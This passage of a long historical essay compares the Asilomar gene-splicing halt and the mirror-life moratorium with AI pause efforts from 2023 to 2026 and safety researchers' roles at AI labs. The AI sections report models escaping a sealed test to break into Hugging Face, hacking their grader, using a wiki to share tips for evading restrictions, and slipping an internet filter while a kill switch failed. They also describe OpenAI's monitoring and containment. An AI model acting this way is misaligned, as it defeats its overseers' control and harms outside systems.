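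J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, is more concerned about how people remember Asilomar. In *Remembering the Future* (2015), he argues that the conference left a belief that scientists should decide which dangers are realistic, and that law and the public can only react afterwards. That belief suits any profession that wants to regulate itself. People who invoke Asilomar today often leave out the Cambridge hearings.

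Defenders reply that the narrow question was the only one that 150 scientists could have settled in a few days. Berg made a related argument in *Nature* in 2008, crediting the meeting's success partly to its openness to journalists. He also thought that scientists had to act while most of them still worked for public institutions, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research. Defenders can also point out that the neglected questions were taken up later. After the Cline affair, the NIH's advisory committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy in public, well before the first approved treatment in 1990.

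The defenders are right that a wider agenda might have produced no rules at all in 1975, but they are less convincing about what came after. Britain set up an advisory group of scientists, trade unionists and other members of the public, and legally required laboratories to notify the authorities of their experiments, whoever funded them. British research continued. American scientists could therefore have accepted more outside control without losing the technology, although a law would have left them less free to revise the rules quickly.

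### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried a similar approach with mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" parts and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that a mirror bacterium might kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not react to a germ whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it. It might still find enough food, because some bacteria can live entirely on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed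 form.

The 38 scientists who signed the warning asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support such work. Some of them, like some of Berg's group, had hoped to do the research themselves. Their request did not cover individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs. Unlike Berg's group, they rejected containment. They argued that laboratories have accidents, and that once someone had built a weakened mirror bacterium, another scientist could fairly easily remove its weaknesses.

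So far, researchers have followed the request. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that some signers had worked on mirror life before deciding against it. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a similar statement, according to Think Global Health. Glickstein (November 2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that a mirror organism could be created in ten to thirty years.

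The request not to make mirror bacteria is easy to obey because nobody can build one yet, whereas biologists in 1974 gave up experiments they could have started immediately. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some scientists may try anyway, because they doubt the danger or think they can control it. It calls for the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to start now on laws and treaties, which take years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise treats voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

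The hardest decisions will probably come well before anyone can build a whole organism. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists already think nobody should make one. A laboratory that held back would give up something valuable and have to trust its rivals to hold back too.

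## Attempts to halt or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI developers for a six-month halt, but no company stopped. Paul Berg and his colleagues had made a similar request of biologists in 1974. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most powerful models, and their chief executives called on the industry to slow down. Campaigners had argued for this throughout those three years, but by then OpenAI's models had also escaped from a test and attacked another company.

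### The 2023 letter

The institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would then audit.

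More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Elon Musk signed too, although about two weeks earlier he had registered the company that became xAI.

In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Promising not to train a more powerful model for six months might therefore have changed OpenAI's plans very little, but the company made no such promise. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Any developer that paused would have given its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and the signers of the open letter had no way to punish a developer that refused.

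### Statements and protests

Later public statements attracted more prominent signatories or more signatures, but had no more effect on training. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a nonbinding one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the leading companies continued their work.

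Street protests stayed small. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. In 2025, a few activists in Britain, India and the San Francisco Bay Area went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, attributed the low turnout to people who understand AI safety, who she said "tend to not like protesting".

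The message may also put people off. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people, and a low score does not mean that readers dismissed the danger. But the result fits what happens outside the trial. At about the time of the London protest, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

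Politicians seem to respond differently. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI talked about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. People who object to a data centre's water use also have no particular reason to want slower model training, so a mass movement built on local harms might win laws that do little to slow AI development.

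### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. The test was supposed to be closed off from the internet, but the models gained access to it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material they needed to finish the test.

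Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei was alarmed mainly by how the models had worked together. Many agents, which are models acting on their own over many steps, cooperated in the attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group also tried to hack the system grading it.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer, though in those cases the models already had internet access, by design or by mistake. Researchers then found that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips for evading restrictions.

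Berg's group asked for a halt because of a danger that nobody had yet seen. People asking AI companies to slow down were in the same position until 2026, which made it easy to dismiss their fears as science fiction, but after July of that year they could point to a real attack.

### OpenAI pauses twice

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社, explains that a model reaches the critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

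On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible abilities as the reasons. Some of the work had restarted by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold while staff studied smaller ones, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

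Altman said the pause would delay later models but not the next one. He was right about the next one, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched by 11 September, five weeks after it first raised the alarm about the model.

The new monitoring was more expensive. Classifiers now checked a model's internal activity as it produced each fragment of a word, and passed anything unusual to an automated investigator, which was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a significant expense for a company short of chips, and it continues after the pause ends.

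The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses its training environment could look up, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI's kill switch then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October.

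OpenAI's training pause became public on 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer, so early reports linked the pause to those websites. OpenAI promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI's researchers worried it would take unauthorised actions to finish them.

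Both pauses were short, but they led to changes that are still in place. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without any connection to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI also came to think that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents as a goal that this documentation be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. These rules will be easier to keep than a halt because they let training continue.

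### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, two months after staff at several AI companies had signed a petition and a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable AI swarm with the same disregard for instructions could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

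He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then whatever agreements those countries could reach with authoritarian governments, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

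Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

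This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 signers also wanted time for shared safety rules and outside audits, and companies could have started on both without a dangerous model to study. Amodei's first two steps are close to those requests. If developers had agreed on rules in 2023, they might have had better containment and monitoring by the time their agents could break into other companies' systems.

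Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. So by mid-September the heads of three frontier companies had spoken in favour of slowing down, but none had agreed to any particular limit.

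### What Anthropic's delay is worth

In November, Anthropic decided to put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. If Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, the delay will continue.

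A six-week delay in training delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because the rest of the company's research carries on. Using a model, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the effect at only two or three days in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones could achieve more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend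 on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

Some members of the AI safety community thought the whole approach was too timid. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November announcement, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

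### The case against slowing down

Amodei rejects a full stop mainly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. People who oppose any slowdown use the same argument against his milder plan. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

The strength of this answer depends on how long the delay has to be. A six-week delay will not give China the lead. But Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, a long enough slowdown requires an agreement with China. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, American companies might manage most of the slowdown by themselves, but only if their lead is at least that long.

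David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, objects more simply that companies are already free to slow down. No law forces anyone to train a bigger model, and the pauses of 2026 showed that a company can stop for a few weeks and survive. His point is also a fair test of sincerity. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days, but nothing prevented Anthropic from adopting one in November instead of settling for 14 days.

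However, Sacks's argument applies only to a company acting alone. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, and Amodei notes that some useful coordination would need the government's support. A company might be willing to wait 90 days only if its rivals did too. Granovetter's rioters had the same problem, which individual freedom to act could not solve.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would help whoever was ahead stay ahead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but does not think the industry should police itself.

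OpenAI was behind, so critics suspected it of a different motive. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Some Chinese commenters quoted by 刘 wondered whether the August pause was marketing, or whether laboratories would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. By September, OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Such a company loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers. This does not prove that OpenAI's stated reasons were false, but outsiders could not check them and could not easily tell a disappointing run from a dangerous one.

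### What caused the pauses

Campaigners had been making the AI safety community's arguments since at least 2023, but no frontier company had paused training in response.

The incidents explain the timing much better. OpenAI named Hugging Face as a reason for the first pause, and the second began on the day a model escaped. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had also stopped training five days before the public knew about it. A company that wanted only to look responsible would probably have announced the pause at once. Almost any software company would shut down part of its systems after a break-in, so OpenAI would probably have stopped some work even without the community.

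Fear of regulation may have affected how much the companies said in public. In August Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company hoping to avoid regulation benefits more from a pause if lawmakers know about it. But a hole in OpenAI's containment, not fear of new laws, explains why it stopped evaluations as well as training in September.

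The community's influence was less direct. The halt of 7 August followed from internal tests of Astra's abilities. OpenAI had a written rule for handling such results partly because members of the community had spread the idea of writing these rules. Its own researchers also raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. So the incidents made the company stop, and earlier work by people worried about AI helped determine what it stopped and what it required before starting again. Something similar happened among the Quakers in 1758. John Woolman had been making his case for years before a war frightened his audience into listening.

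Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence for the community's influence, because many of the company's founders and staff belong to it and no new incident forced the decision. But two months earlier, Amodei had named Hugging Face as one of the two things that changed his mind.

### Why the biologists found it easier

The number of organisations involved does not explain why biologists stopped in 1974 and AI companies did not in 2023. Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and even fewer companies could train a model better than GPT-4 in 2023.

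The biologists were asked to stop much less, so they could continue most of their research. The signers of the 2023 letter also asked for only a few months, but they wanted companies to stop the one activity their next products depended on. They also did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 looked more like the biologists' halt, since they covered particular kinds of training on particular models, and the company could say roughly what had to be fixed before work restarted.

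Unlike most of the 2023 signers, Berg's group was restricting its own work. By September 2026 Amodei and Altman were also asking for restraint that would bind them, but they wanted it to bind their rivals as well. Biologists could trust their rivals more easily, because a biologist who broke the halt would have gained little without publishing the experiment, which would have revealed the violation. An AI company can train a model in secret for months and profit from it without ever describing how the model was trained.

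After the halt, the National Institutes of Health could refuse money to any biologist who ignored the agency's rules. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who have shown little interest in setting such conditions. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, some of its shareholders were complaining that revenue was growing too slowly.

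## Safety researchers who founded and joined AI companies

Most people who signed the 2023 pause letter had no say over what AI companies trained. Other members of the AI safety community had sought that influence by working inside the companies. They helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, led safety teams and sat on OpenAI's board. Most of the industry now uses at least one technique they developed. But they had less power than their positions suggested, and by November 2026 some of their former allies were calling Anthropic a danger.

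### Three companies founded out of distrust

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already thought that what they hoped to build was dangerous, and in 2011 he told readers of LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran. Transformer describes DeepMind as an early home for people working on alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values, because it offered more resources than a university could. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never disclosed who sat on it, and in 2021 it ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence.

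Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google with advanced AI. They made it a non-profit so that it would not have to earn a return. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also motivated them, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

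Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and became its vice-president of research. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises reporting by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic on how Amodei lost faith in OpenAI's leaders. In 2017 two of those leaders discussed auctioning the rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. Amodei wrote to them that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company never considered selling the technology to any country.

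Amodei later fought over a clause in OpenAI's charter. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project and help it if that project came close to building AI as capable as people. OpenAI would most likely do that by letting the other project buy it, so Amodei wanted to be sure that Microsoft, which was about to invest $1 billion, could not veto a sale. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree.

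Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, and that Amodei's personal conflicts with Altman also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, as did much of the early money, including investments from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

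### What they brought with them

The most widely adopted technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version in 2017. They wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices and scored the robot's attempts. The robot trained to get high scores and learned to do a backflip from about 900 of the person's choices.

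OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT came out that November. Nearly every large developer now uses some form of the method, so it easily passes the test of adoption. Developers gave up little by adopting it, though, because it made their products better.

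Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, has less obvious commercial value. Chris Olah led this work at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability one of its main research programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the funders close to them. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own interpretability work. The research requires salaries and computing power, but a company can fund it without delaying a product.

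Safety teams occasionally caused larger setbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might match human intelligence. Their concerns delayed Microsoft's investment by several months, but GPT-3 came nowhere near that level. Amodei also pushed for reviews of whether publishing research could help people do harm, when OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share their work.

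A former employee told Transformer that OpenAI's reviews later involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for anything unflattering. Another, a former researcher, said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Safety researchers at such a company may know more than outsiders about what is going wrong, but they are not as free to discuss it.

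### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's structure seemed to give cautious people control. The company had added a commercial arm in 2019, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole organization and had no duty to make money for investors. Two of the board's six members in November 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. A third, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led its research on controlling AI much smarter than people.

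On Friday 17 November, those three and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, dismissed Altman. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later explained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had tried to force her off the board over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

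The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without its staff or Microsoft. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth very little if everyone had left. Sutskever signed the letter too. By the following Wednesday, Altman was back as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

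Money was probably not the only reason. The directors never told employees what Altman had done, so employees could not judge the accusation against a leader most of them liked. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for two of the five days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors had halted a dangerous model and explained why.

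Still, the crisis showed that a company's board needs the consent of employees who can leave and of the company's funders. OpenAI's researchers were hard to replace, and they used that leverage to get Sam Altman reinstated after the board removed him. The next year, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

### A fifth of the computing power

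Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to work out how to control superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with OpenAI's supply. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it had promised the team 20 units over four years, or about five a year.

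Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the share. OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just quit when he wrote this, but his complaint agrees with what other people told Fortune. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

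The promise lasted ten months. The team needed the same chips as the people building products, and OpenAI never had to report how many it had given the team. Quaker meetings, by contrast, had to report on their members' conduct.

### Whether joining sped up the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find money when few investors took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history mostly supports him. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared Google, and Anthropic's founders started theirs because they distrusted OpenAI. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts that Transformer quotes, Daniel Filan of METR said that if people very worried about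 climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Safety researchers also contributed technical ideas. In 2017 Amodei wrote an essay arguing that a machine's intelligence depends mainly on its scale. His team later worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. These laws gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. Training with human feedback then turned the resulting models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

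In 2023, Christiano defended his work on training language models with human feedback. He thought it had sped up progress only a little, since other people would soon have found ways to make the models useful. Holding the technique back, he argued, would have hidden what the models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. Tallinn has made a similar case for his investments in AI companies, saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere.

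The researchers are probably right that somebody else would have built these systems. Google, which was richer than OpenAI, had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and outsiders had replicated GPT-2 within months. But somebody else might have taken a year or two longer, and Amodei himself now thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

Defenders also argue that other builders would have been less careful. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded companies on safety and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both xAI and Meta a D. The three companies with the closest ties to the community got the highest grades. The institute belongs to that community, so it graded them on things the community values. Even so, it gave none of the companies more than a D for their plans to control AI smarter than people.

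Whether joining helped depends on whether having a careful company in the lead reduced the risk of disaster more than the extra competition increased it. Suppose the risk is 20% if careless companies lead and 15% if a careful one does. Suppose also that the extra competition removes two years of preparation, each of which would have cut the risk by three percentage points. Joining then lowers the risk by five points but raises it by six, a net increase of one point. Nobody knows the real figures, and a small change in either estimate could reverse the result.

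Anthropic first tried to have influence without racing. It trained the original Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic gave up an early lead in the market and slowed the competition by a few months at most. It now stays in the race because of a lesson Amodei says he has learned repeatedly, that a company's good example is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

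### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the largest share offering ever. Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's supporters can take this as proof that a company can be frank about the danger and still succeed, while critics can reply that the warning changed nothing.

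The founders had tried to protect the company's mission from its new shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A separate share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would give them a formal way to defeat the board, which OpenAI's staff and popular chief executive could do only after threatening to leave.

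Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would fall behind its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself, and that the company would not slow down alone. But a month later it announced its training delay without waiting for rivals, so its leaders were apparently willing to give up somewhat more than they had told investors.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its own pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center added in its announcement that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and had lobbied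 to weaken safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Not all had the same objection. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, presumably does not object to Anthropic racing. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competitor, xAI, and Hendrycks has advised it.

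The signatures from inside the AI safety community mean more. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". These people used to be Anthropic's natural defenders. They singled it out because it alone claims to be a safety company. Its good reputation therefore exposed it to a charge of hypocrisy that its rivals largely escape.

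Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, made a more careful argument on the day of the sale. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he admits he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He faults Amodei for avoiding a television interviewer's direct question about whether AI could kill everyone.

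Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, when Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed nine complaints, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also pointed to sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, who is often critical, accepts that these were sacrifices.

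Anthropic's sacrifices for safety are more convincing than OpenAI's promise of computing power. But Anthropic has not yet risked its place among the leading AI companies, which is the sacrifice Soares has in mind.

### A small circle

People who move between the companies, their funders and their evaluators often know each other well. Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and later rewrote Anthropic's safety policy, is married to Daniela Amodei. Christiano, whose wife is a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, founded the research centre where METR began and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of this is improper, and a field that few people took seriously for a decade was bound to be close-knit, but it means that people may have to test or regulate their friends' work.

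Members of the community complain about this too. In the survey of 17 experts, insularity was among the most common answers to a question about the field's big mistakes. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Some researchers also worry about groupthink. They have compared studies of scheming by AI models with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes were too quick to see it.

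The policy commentator Anton Leicht defends relying on insiders. He thinks the community's best asset is its credibility as a group of experts, and that a popular movement could lose sight of extinction risk as it took on other people's concerns. He may be right about that danger, but experts are credible only while people believe they are independent.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, points out that Anthropic's public offering made many effective altruists on its staff very rich, and that the company encourages new employees to pledge shares to charity. Some employees have reportedly said they will give to organisations close to the movement. If they do, groups whose job is to criticise Anthropic could come to rely on donors whose wealth depends on its share price.

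## Staff petitions, refusals and resignations at AI companies

Safety researchers who join AI companies can, as employees, sign petitions, refuse work or quit. Companies have usually agreed to staff requests when they had little to lose. Google gave up a small military contract in 2018, and OpenAI stopped threatening to take away departing staff's shares in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a petition in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to act but made no requests of the companies. Companies have conceded much less to staff who want them to stop training more powerful models.

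### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave. But someone who has left can no longer argue in meetings, and the people who care most are often the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed this on Nigeria's railways, where the customers who most disliked the bad service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand better.

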